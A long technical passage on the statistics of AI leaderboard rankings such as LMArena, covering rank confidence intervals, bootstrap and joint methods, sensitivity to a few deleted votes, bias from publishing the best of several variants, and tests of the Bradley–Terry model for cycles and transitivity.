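| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
| 262 | Claude 3 Opus | 1322 ± 3 | 194,909 | 250–274 |
| 265 | Molmo 2 8B | 1321 ± 21 | 819 | 225–295 |

The ratings of Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same margin of error, ±10 points. Gemini 4 Carbon is at the top, where few systems are close together, so its margin covers 3 places in the ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is around 1485, where dozens of systems lie within 20 points of one another, so its margin covers 42 places.

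### Overlapping intervals and direct tests

The spreads in the three-system example allow either A or B to be first, but a direct test of the gap between them is more conclusive. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, computes 95% intervals, so a margin of ±10 corresponds to a standard error of 10/1.96 = 5.1 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.1 × √2 = 7.2 points. The 15-point gap is then z = 15/7.2 ≈ 2.1 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for A's lead is 15 ± 14 points.

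The intervals overlap anyway because the spread rule allows for A's score being 10 points too high while B's is 10 points too low, which is much less likely than either error alone. With margins of ±10, the spread rule separates two systems only if their scores differ by more than 20 points, while the direct test requires a difference of 14. If two systems are equally good, the direct test wrongly separates them 5% of the time and the spread rule 0.6% of the time.

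Assuming independent errors is reasonable when there are many systems, but with three systems and a fixed average score, the correlation between the errors lowers z to 1.7.

In the November table, Muse Wonder's spread starts at 1, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads it by 15 ± 12 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 11 ± 8. Each test alone puts Muse Wonder behind. The two Gemini systems are 4 ± 11 points apart, so the votes do not show which is better.

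### Intervals that hold jointly

The 5% error rate of a direct test applies to one pair that the analyst picked before seeing the results. A claim about a system's rank depends on comparing it with every rival, and one wrong comparison can make the claim false. On a leaderboard of 427 systems, about 21 of the 95% intervals will miss the true score even if every assumption holds.

Arena's rule is cautious about any one pair, but that caution runs out as the field grows. Suppose several systems are equally good and have equal margins and independent errors. The chance that the rule separates at least two of them is:

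| Equally good systems | Chance of at least one false separation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 50 | 81% |

In its 2024 paper on Arena, LMSYS proposed a joint confidence region, which has a 95% chance of containing all the true scores at once. The region uses the sandwich estimate of the variances and a cutoff from the chi-squared distribution. A system's approximate rank is 1 plus the number of rivals whose lowest value in the region exceeds the system's highest value. With 95% probability, no system gets a rank worse than its true one. If the count instead includes every rival whose highest value exceeds the system's lowest value, then with 95% probability no system gets a rank better than its true one.

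The rank spreads use the same counting method, but with separate 95% intervals for each system. Gemini 4 Argon's margin of ±5 on 20,779 votes matches the information formula's result for a single 95% interval, with no widening to account for the other 426 systems. The spreads therefore have no 95% guarantee of covering all the true ranks at once.

The chi-squared region, by contrast, is too wide because it covers every weighted combination of the scores, which is far more than a ranking needs. With 427 systems, its bounds for each score lie 21.8 standard errors from the estimate, so an interval of ±10 would become ±111.

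Rank intervals made by resampling the votes and ranking the systems in every refit are unreliable when systems are nearly tied. Suppose 50 systems are almost equal and A is truly the best by a tiny margin. Its estimated rank could be anywhere from 1 to 50. If the estimate falls in the middle, the middle 95% of its resampled ranks runs from about 5 to 46, which leaves out the true rank of 1. The resampled scores vary around the estimated scores, so chance gaps between the estimates carry over into the resampled ranks as if they were real. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found in simulations that such intervals had the right joint coverage only when the true values were very far apart, and it advises against them.

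*Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) gives a confidence interval for the rank of one system chosen in advance. The method puts an interval of ±1.96 standard errors around that system's estimated score and a wider one, slightly more than ±√(2 ln n) standard errors, around each of the others, where n is the number of systems. If n₁ of the other intervals lie wholly above the chosen system's interval and n₂ lie wholly below it, the confidence interval for its rank runs from n₁ + 1 to n − n₂.

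For 427 systems, √(2 ln n) is 3.48, which widens Gemini 4 Carbon's spread in the November table from 1–3 to 1–4. As n grows, the wider intervals almost never miss, so nearly all of the permitted 5% error can be allotted to the chosen system's interval. But convergence is slow. At 3.48 standard errors, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the 426 rivals' intervals misses, though a miss matters only if it changes that rival's position relative to the chosen system. Making the intervals a tenth wider cuts the chance to about 5%. The rule is also unsuitable for six or fewer systems, because the rivals' intervals can then be narrower than the ordinary one.

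McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used the method to rank ten ways of detecting wrong answers from language models. They had no votes, so they simulated 100 matches between each pair of detection methods for every combination of model and data set. In each match, they drew both detection methods' accuracies from their estimated error distributions. The resulting rank intervals are narrow, and one runs from 6 to 6. But the researchers chose the number of matches, and simulating 1,000 instead of 100 would make the score intervals about a third as wide without any new data.

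### Bootstrapping the largest error

A rank depends only on the signs of the gaps between systems, so a method can target the gaps directly. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, replace the usual 1.96 with a larger critical value that covers the worst error among all the gaps. Their model has judges pick the best of several items, and with two items it is the Bradley–Terry model. The critical value comes from a multiplier bootstrap:

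1. Calculate how much each vote contributes to the error in each gap, using the vote's slope and the information in all the votes.
2. Draw a random number for each vote from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply that vote's contributions by it.
3. Add the results to get a simulated error for every gap, divide each by its standard error and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times. The critical value is the number that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.

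No step requires refitting the model. Each vote gets one random number for all the gaps it affects, so the simulated errors are correlated in the same way as the real ones, which are correlated because all the gaps between one system and its rivals share that system's own error. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the comparisons and ignores this correlation. Fan and colleagues prove that their rank intervals are narrower than Bonferroni intervals. Their method can also test whether a system belongs in the top K, or produce a list that contains the whole top K with 95% confidence.

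The next table compares the methods for 427 systems with margins of ±10 and independent errors. The bootstrap figures are what an ideal bootstrap would produce.

| Method | Gap needed to separate two systems | What has a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 14 points | One pair chosen in advance |
| Arena's rank spread | 20 points | No joint guarantee |
| Largest-error bootstrap, one system | 26 points | That system's rank |
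| Gao and colleagues | 28 points | That system's rank, for very large fields |
| Largest-error bootstrap, all pairs | 35 points | All 427 ranks |
| Bonferroni on every score interval | 39 points | All 427 ranks |
| Chi-squared region | 222 points | All ranks and every combination of scores |

A gap of about 26 points is enough for a reader who cares about one system, but claims about the whole list need about 35, unless the systems have more votes. The joint methods don't always widen the rank spreads. In the three-system example, a joint test of all three gaps requires z ≈ 2.3 for each gap. A's lead over C meets this (3.0) and its lead over B does not, so the spreads are still 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C.

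Later papers apply the approach to other kinds of score. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) applies the multiplier bootstrap to scores from a random walk among the items, a method related to the Markov chain method that Daynauth and colleagues tested. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that the theory behind this bootstrap requires the number of votes for each compared set to grow. The 2026 paper instead simulates the errors from the fitted model, which works with a single vote per compared pair.

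Two studies apply joint intervals to language models, whose order can depend on the task. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) estimates a separate ranking for each task from sparse votes and uses the multiplier bootstrap to decide which gaps are clear. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the scores vary with features of the prompt. It calls the order of two systems "resolved" if the joint interval for their gap excludes zero, and "unresolved" otherwise. A leaderboard could print "unresolved" instead of giving the two systems different ranks.

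### How few votes can change first place

Intervals describe how scores would vary with a new random sample of votes. Another check is whether a result depends on a few votes.

An influence score estimates how much a fitted gap would change if the analyst deleted one vote. Because the slopes of all the votes add up to zero at the fitted scores, deleting a vote with slope S − p leaves a total of −(S − p), and the fit moves to bring it back to zero. With two systems, the gap changes by about

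−(S − p) / I

where I is the total information. If A has a 60–40 record against B, then p is 0.6 and I is 24. Deleting one of A's wins lowers its lead by 0.4/24 = 0.017 log-odds, or 2.9 points. Deleting one of its losses raises the lead by 0.6/24 = 0.025, or 4.3 points. Unexpected results have the most influence. A loss to a very weak opponent, with p = 0.95, has nearly twice the effect of a loss to an equal. In a larger field the matrix of information replaces I, so a vote between two other systems can also shift the gap slightly.

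Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used influence scores to look for small sets of votes that decide the top places. They take a pair of systems with close scores, rank all the votes by their influence on the gap between the two, delete the votes that most favour the leader and refit the model. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search may miss smaller sets that would also reverse the order.

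| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

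Deleting two human votes from the Arena data moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both comparisons to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five. Rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on language-model judgments.

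If deleting two votes changes which system ranks first, the top two were nearly level. Suppose a system has 5,000 votes with 0.2 units of information each, or 1,000 in total. Deleting two losses in matches that the model gave it a 0.95 probability of winning raises its score by 1.9/1,000 = 0.0019 log-odds, or about a third of an Elo point. Its margin of error is about ±11 points. A lead that two votes can reverse is therefore far too small to separate the systems, and a rank spread would already show both as possible leaders. Huang and colleagues also find that reversals are easiest where scores are close.

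The share of votes that must be deleted to erase a lead is also a poor guide to the lead's statistical significance, because it measures the lead's size. If one of two systems wins 51.4% of the votes between them, it leads by 10 points. Deleting 2.9% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, erases that lead whether there are 1,000 votes or a million. With 100,000 votes, the lead is nine standard errors from zero, so sampling error could not plausibly explain it, but the same 2.9% deletion would still erase it.

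How secure a place is also depends on the number of systems. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust than Arena because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also ranks only six systems, so on average each takes part in a third of the votes. The Arena data have 64 systems, and each takes part in about 3% of the votes, so changing one system's score by a given amount takes a much smaller share of the total. The sports data fit this explanation, since the ten-player tennis set is robust and the larger basketball set is not.

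In 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the check to adding votes and reversing the outcomes of existing ones. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, they changed first place by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Huang and colleagues had changed first place with two deletions, but neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

A stricter test required a lower-ranked system to overtake the one above it by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. The number of deletions rose from 2 to 19 for the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 in the Arena data, and from 13 to 62 for the boundary between second and third place in MT-bench. In the tennis data, no set of deletions within the 5% limit was enough. Nineteen votes is still few, but that boundary is in the middle of the list, not at first place.

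Worst-case changes barely affect the overall order. Thirty well-chosen reversals in the Arena data lowered the rank correlation with the original list (Kendall's τ) to about 0.985, which corresponds to swapping about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of systems. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. Deleting the most influential system and its votes, 6.2% of the total, had a larger effect, moving 28 other systems, one of them by ten places. Shifts like these can come from sampling error among systems with similar ratings or from a model that fits poorly.

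Anyone who plants votes deliberately can exploit the same sensitivity, which gives voting sites a reason to limit and screen the votes they accept.

### Picking the best of several variants

Intervals also assume that nobody selected a score because it was high. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a system and publishes only the one with the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the published score will on average be about 8 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true value. The table gives this overestimate for other numbers of variants. Its last column compares the published variant with an equally good rival that entered only once and has the same standard error.

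| Variants tested | Average excess in the highest score | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true score | Chance that it ranks above the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 95% | 67% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 78% | 91% |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 28% | 98% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as each one collects more votes. Quadrupling the votes halves it.

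*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a small group of companies could test several variants privately on Arena and publish only their preferred one, with Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. The study analysed 2 million votes on 243 systems from 42 providers, by Cohere's count. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted multiple variants to Arena and reported that identical or nearly identical systems could gain from repeated entry.

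LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. LMArena said it had published its policy on unreleased systems in March 2024 and let any company test as many variants as its capacity allowed. In its simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. This is close to the excess of about 13 points expected from the table, given a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes.

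*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, explains most of the gap between 11 points and 100. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose, without fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Real differences between variants and sampling error both contribute to such a spread. A 100-point gain from testing ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times the sampling error after 3,000 votes. Only about one point of that gain would be luck. A company that finds a variant 100 points stronger has therefore found one that Arena's voters do prefer. That variant may not be better for other purposes, and a company that can run many private tests has more chances to fit its system to those voters.

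LMArena's objection is weaker for identical submissions. LMArena points out that two entries of the same system scored 1069 (±27) and 1054 (about ±20), with overlapping intervals. The 15-point difference is well within the margin of error, but a company free to publish either score would publish the higher one. With errors that large, the higher score of two identical entries will overstate the system's strength by about 7 points on average.

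Collecting new votes after the choice can correct this bias. LMArena argues that the bias soon vanishes because testing continues. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. If the final score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 earlier ones only halves the bias, from about 12 points to 6 for the best of 11 equally strong variants. A score based only on the new votes would not have this bias.

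A site's rule for when to stop testing can introduce a similar bias. LMArena's policy is to list a public system after 3,000 votes, or earlier if its interval is small enough to distinguish it from its neighbours. A system on a lucky streak qualifies for early listing sooner than an equally good system without one, so some early listings will overstate the gap between a newcomer and its neighbours.

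## Testing whether the model fits the votes

Suppose system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. Every system has won 100 of its 200 votes, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The 95% interval for A's lead over B is an ordinary 0 ± 56 points, so neither the scores nor the intervals reveal the cycle.

To find it, the analyst has to compare the fitted win rates with the observed ones.

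### Residuals and deviance

A pair residual is the observed number of wins minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the number of wins. The fit expects A to win 50 of its 100 votes against B, so the residual is

(60 − 50) / √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2

B's residual against C and C's against A are also 2. A residual of 2 would be mildly surprising for a single pair with a known win rate. It is much more surprising here because the model fits two free scores to only three observed win rates, which pulls its predictions towards the data. If the model were correct, the residuals in this example would have a standard deviation of √(1/3), or 0.58, so a value of 2 is about 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

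The deviance combines all the pairs in one test. It compares the Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own win rate and therefore reproduces the record exactly. Twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods is

D = 2 Σ [w_ij ln(w_ij / (n_ij p_ij)) + w_ji ln(w_ji / (n_ij p_ji))]

with one term for each pair. In the cycle, each pair adds 2 × (60 ln 1.2 + 40 ln 0.8) = 4.03, for a total of 12.1. If the model is right, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of free scores, here 3 − 2 = 1. The chance of a deviance of 12.1 or more is then about 0.0005.

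The next table adds the two records from the section on fitting that share the same scores.

| A–B | B–C | A–C | Fitted scores of A, B and C | Deviance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 69–31 | 70, 0, −70 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 40–60 | 0, 0, 0 | 12.1 | 0.0005 |
| 90–10 | 90–10 | 39–61 | 70, 0, −70 | 129 | below 10⁻²⁸ |

On a leaderboard of 230 systems, the deviance has up to 26,335 − 229 = 26,106 degrees of freedom, and the chi-squared approximation fails if many pairs have only a few votes. A pair of equal systems with a single vote adds 2 ln 2 = 1.39 to the deviance whichever system wins. The chi-squared distribution has a mean of only 1 per degree of freedom, so the total looks too large even when the model is right. The analyst can instead simulate many sets of votes from the fitted model, refit the model to each set and check how often the simulated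 deviance exceeds the observed one.

Both versions of the test assume independent votes. If people vote repeatedly and the design effect is 2, the deviance will be about twice its degrees of freedom even if the model is correct. A large deviance can therefore mean that the model is wrong, that the votes are dependent, or both.

The residuals then show which pairs the model fits poorly. With 26,335 pairs, about 1,200 standardised residuals will lie beyond ±2 by chance, so a pattern among them, such as one company's systems always doing better than predicted against another's, is more informative than any single large value.

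### Plots of predicted against observed win rates

A calibration plot groups the votes by predicted win probability and shows the observed win rate in each group. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

This plot cannot detect the cycle. Every prediction is 50%, and if the data list the two systems in random order, the first one wins about half the time. The plot's single point lies on the diagonal because it averages A's higher-than-predicted win rate against B with its lower-than-predicted win rate against C. A plot with one dot per pair shows the problem, since all three dots lie ten percentage points away from their predictions.

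A related summary is the calibration slope, the slope from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out correctly, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. On the votes used for a maximum-likelihood fit, the overall slope is always exactly 1, because otherwise rescaling the scores would increase the likelihood. The slope is therefore informative only for held-out votes or a subset of the pairs.

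### Degrees of transitivity

The word "transitive" covers several conditions of different strength. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 70%. The conditions then require the following:

| Condition | A's win rate over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 60%, the smaller of the two rates |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 70%, the larger of the two rates |
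| Bradley–Terry model | exactly 77.8% |

Each condition implies those above it, as Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) set out in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model therefore both imply weak, moderate and strong transitivity. Fang and colleagues note that strong transitivity also holds in the usual extensions for ties, if a tie counts as half a win.

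Votes can satisfy strong transitivity without fitting Bradley–Terry. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the better system wins 60% of votes in every pair. This satisfies strong transitivity, but Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C more often than it beats B. With equal votes per pair, the fitted win rates are 56.7% for A over B, 56.7% for B over C and 63.3% for A over C. The ranking is still correct. With 100 votes per pair, the expected misfit adds only 1.3 to the deviance, which is too little to notice. With 1,000 votes per pair, it adds 13.

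Rejecting strong transitivity therefore rules out Bradley–Terry but does not prove a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong transitivity on choices that language models made between pairs of options. The test rejected it for nearly all combinations of model and data set, and the violations remained after controls for system prompts, presentation order and item labels. Those choices reflect the models' own preferences, which may be less consistent than their judgments of which of two answers is better.

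### Tests on 1.49 million Arena votes

Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight sets of results, including 1,493,621 Arena votes on 129 systems. They split the votes at random into two halves and used the first half to construct two extra features for each vote. They then fitted the second half with and without these features. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the features can improve the fit only by chance, so twice the gain in log-likelihood should follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. They scaled up that distribution by a factor of 1.25 to allow for the model's many scores.

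Tang and colleagues' first features were the two systems' scores from the first half of the votes. The test did not reject Bradley–Terry on the Arena data, but these features had almost no chance of detecting misfit. The model already fits a separate score for every system, so the difference between the two old scores adds nothing. Only their sum is new, and it can't help predict whether the first system wins, because it is the same in either order and Tang and colleagues randomised the order. The same argument makes it hard to interpret the strong rejections that these features gave on sparser records such as chess and tennis.

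For Arena and the other dense records, they tried a second set of features. They gave each system two numbers, u and v, and trained them on the first half of the votes so that uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ predicted the log-odds of i beating j. This expression changes sign when the two systems swap places, and it can represent cycles. The new features were the products uᵢvⱼ and uⱼvᵢ, and with them the test rejected Bradley–Terry with p = 0.001. Doubling the p-value to account for trying two sets of features gives only 0.002.

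The rejection is statistically convincing, but the departure from the model is tiny. In this test, p = 0.001 corresponds to a total log-likelihood gain of about 9 across roughly 750,000 votes.

Arena chose some pairs according to earlier results, so later votes in one half could carry information about outcomes in the other half. Tang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the features were the two systems' Elo ratings just before the vote, computed only from earlier votes. It rejected the model on Arena with p < 10⁻¹⁰ for step sizes equivalent to both K = 1.7 and K = 14.

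These features are not redundant, because the gap between two Elo ratings changes over time while the gap between two fitted scores does not. This makes the test sensitive to drift. If a company alters a hosted system, or voters begin asking harder questions, a recent rating will predict better than a constant score. A rejection is therefore evidence against scores staying constant over the 16 months of voting, but provides little evidence about cycles.

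### How well the rejected model predicts

Tang and colleagues also compared how well each of several methods predicted a vote before that vote was used to update the method's estimates. Two of the methods, Elo2k and the pairwise table, can represent cycles. Elo2k gives each system eight numbers instead of one. The pairwise table keeps a separate win rate for each pair, starting from five imaginary wins on each side. The table below also covers a second data set, of games between 27 types of deck in the card game Hearthstone. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.6931.

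| Method | Log loss, Arena | Log loss, Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | 0.6602 | 0.6893 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 | 0.6894 |
| Elo2k | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Pairwise table | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

On Hearthstone, allowing for cycles more than doubles the improvement over a coin flip, from 0.0033 to 0.0084. On Arena it gives no improvement. Tang and colleagues explain Elo's success on sparse records by noting that richer models need more data to learn their extra parameters. Sparse data probably doesn't explain the Arena result, since Arena has about 23,000 votes per system. They also found that even with all the votes known in advance, the best fixed Elo2k scores predicted Arena votes barely better than the best single scores. Any cycles among these systems are too weak to matter for prediction.

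The regret bound described earlier could not have shown this, because it compares Elo only with the best fixed scores.

### Statistical misfit and practical misfit

With enough votes, a test will reject any model that is not exactly true. The analyst also needs to know how far off the predictions are and whether the errors affect the conclusion.

A more specific hypothesis from choice theory is that people compare nearly identical options on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more often than the overall scores imply. Leaderboards contain many near-copies, such as dated versions of one system. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes. They multiplied the score gap between each pair of related models by a factor that depends on how the two are related, and fitted these factors along with the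 scores. Under Bradley–Terry, every factor equals 1.

| Relationship | Fitted factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one system | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

The likelihood-ratio statistic was 177.6 on three degrees of freedom. The votes varied more than independent votes would under the model, with a sum of squared residuals 1.71 times its degrees of freedom. Bakshi and colleagues therefore divided the statistic by 1.71, which gave 104 and a p-value below 10⁻²¹.

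The figure of 1.71 also gives a rough measure of the overall misfit. It comes from 2,650 pairs with 1.14 million decisive votes and is about 25 standard deviations above 1, the value expected from a correct model with independent votes. Even if misfit caused all of the excess, the typical error in a predicted win rate would be only about two percentage points. Repeated votes by the same people probably account for some of the excess, which would make the misfit smaller.

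Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no fitted scores. For each pair with at least three shared opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by results against those opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, a line fitted through these points should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for pairs of unrelated systems, 1.28 for different versions of one system, 1.23 for different sizes of one system, and 1.10 for systems from the same company.

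Two of their examples show why a large residual and a large error are different things:

| Pair | Decisive votes | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 7,797 | 60.3% | 64.7% | about 8 |
| Yi-large-preview over Yi-large | 229 | 55% | 65% | about 3 |

The Llama prediction comes from shared opponents and the Yi prediction from the fitted scores. The last column does not account for uncertainty in either prediction. The evidence of misfit is stronger for Llama, but the prediction error is more than twice as large for Yi.

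Whether such errors matter depends on the use. Correcting for the relationships barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated systems. The correction moved systems by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no related pair swapped places. On held-out votes between related systems, the plain model had a calibration slope of 1.09, so when it predicts a 70% win rate, the actual rate should be about 71.6%.

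A company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one cares about the pairs that the model predicts worst. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly were enough to estimate the win rate to within three points. Votes from comparisons with other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

### Newer tests for cycles and transitivity

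The deviance test works best with many votes per pair, but large leaderboards often have few. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a test for this case. It uses the imaginary walker from the Markov chain method, who moves from system to system and favours those that win. If Bradley–Terry holds, the walker crosses from A to B as often as from B to A in the long run. In the opening example, the walker spends a third of the time at each system but tends to go from B to A to C and back to B. The test measures this imbalance over all pairs with at least two votes.

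Makur and Singh prove that, if all pairs meet equally often, the smallest average misfit that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of systems and k is the number of votes per pair. Because the test combines evidence from all pairs, with 230 systems it can detect an average misfit about 15 times smaller than it could from the votes on one pair. A few votes per pair can therefore be enough, provided that no win rate is too close to 0% or 100% and the pairings connect the systems well.

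They also show that a misfit of order 1/√n is enough to make the Markov chain ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. In their example, the two systems that swap places have almost the same average win rate, so the error would hardly matter to a reader. When all pairs meet equally often, a maximum-likelihood fit can't produce this difference because it ranks systems by total wins.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test directly for cycles. They split the average outcomes for all pairs into a part that score differences can explain and a cyclical part. Their test statistic is the sum of squared residuals across pairs, weighted by the number of comparisons, and they obtain its critical values by simulation. In their simulations, the test detected cycles much better than Kendall and Smith's classical 1940 test. It also found cyclical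 patterns among American basketball teams.

They derive the tests for numerical outcomes, such as winning margins, and treat yes-or-no votes as an extension. The idea carries over to log-odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the opening example, each is ln(60/40) = 0.405, so the sum is 1.216, with a standard error of 0.354. The sum is therefore 3.4 standard errors from zero, close to the result of the deviance test.

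Checks like these work only where the comparisons form loops. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests have no power if the compared pairs form a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two systems. A tree linking n systems has n − 1 pairs, so the model's n − 1 free scores can reproduce any win rates for those pairs exactly. Makur and Singh point out that votes cannot be used to test whether the model holds for a pair that has never been compared.

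An example from Tang and colleagues shows how misleading a perfect fit can be. Five systems satisfy strong transitivity in the order 1 to 5, but only four pairs ever meet:

| Pair | Win rate of the first system |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |

The Bradley–Terry scores, with system 5 at zero, are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0. They match all four win rates, so the expected misfit is zero. But they predict that system 3 would beat system 2 in 98% of votes, when the true rate is 40%. Bootstrap intervals from 10,000 simulated votes were 4.18 to 4.68 for system 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for system 2, so the wrong ranking looks well established. Only votes between systems 2 and 3, or a loop of comparisons that includes both, could reveal the error.

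All of these tests assume Bradley–Terry or some form of transitivity and look for evidence against it. If they find none, the reason may be too few votes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so a rejection is evidence for a consistent order.

For three systems, the statistic is the drop in twice the maximized log-likelihood when the win rates must form a cycle or lie on the border of one. Suppose A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 69–31. Lowering A's win rate over C to 50% reaches the border and reduces twice the log-likelihood by 14.8. Lowering both 60% rates to 50% also reaches the border and reduces it by about 4.03 each, or 8.05 in total. The statistic is the smaller reduction, 8.05. It exceeds the 5% critical value of 4.23 and the 1% value of 7.29, so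 these 300 votes support weak transitivity.

With more systems, the statistic is the smallest value over all trios, and the critical value stays the same. Every trio must therefore pass, and 230 systems form about two million of them. If the better system wins 55% of the votes in every pair, a typical trio reaches 4.23 only after about 420 votes per pair, or 11 million votes in total. The test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, so it suits small, balanced evaluations, not public voting sites.

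### Scores that depend on which pairs meet

When Bradley–Terry holds, meeting some opponents more often than others does not bias a system's score. When the model is wrong, the scores depend on the pairing. Take the opening cycle again and keep every win rate at 60%, but let one pair have 900 votes while the other two have 100 each:

| Pair with 900 votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
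| A–B | A, 30 points | C, 0 points | B, −30 points |
| B–C | B, 30 points | A, 0 points | C, −30 points |
| C–A | C, 30 points | B, 0 points | A, −30 points |

In the first row, A leads B by 59 ± 22 points, so the interval excludes zero. An operator could put any of the three systems first by changing the pairing, and each result would look statistically significant.

The usual remedy is inverse weighting, which LMSYS uses to make every pair count equally. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* bases the weights on each pair's share of the recorded votes instead of the site's sampling probabilities. In the example, a vote on a rare pair then counts nine times as much as a vote on the common pair, and the three scores become equal again.

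The weights make the scores independent of the site's pairing choices, but also less precise. The margin of error for A's lead over B rises from ±22 to about ±35 points, because the result now depends heavily on the 200 votes from the rare pairs. On a large site, a pair with three votes would count as much as a pair with 3,000. Weighting also can't add information about pairs that were never compared, so it would not correct the five-system example.

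Weighting every pair equally gives a comparison between two obsolete systems as much influence as one between the two leaders, and the scores still depend on which systems are included. Suppose a company adds an exact copy of C to the cycle and every pair receives 100 votes. B now has 160 wins, the two copies of C have 150 each, and A has 140. B moves from a tie into first place, even though no system's win rate against any other has changed.

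When the model doesn't fit, there are no true Bradley–Terry strengths for a confidence interval to contain. A sandwich interval instead covers the best-fitting scores, the ones that would minimise the average log loss if the site collected unlimited votes with the same pairing, or with the weighted pairing if it uses weights. The interval of 59 ± 22 is valid for the best-fitting scores when A and B meet nine times as often as the other pairs. A second site with the same systems and the same kind of voters, but with equal pairing, could report a lead of 0 ± 22. Both intervals would be correct because they estimate different best-fitting scores.

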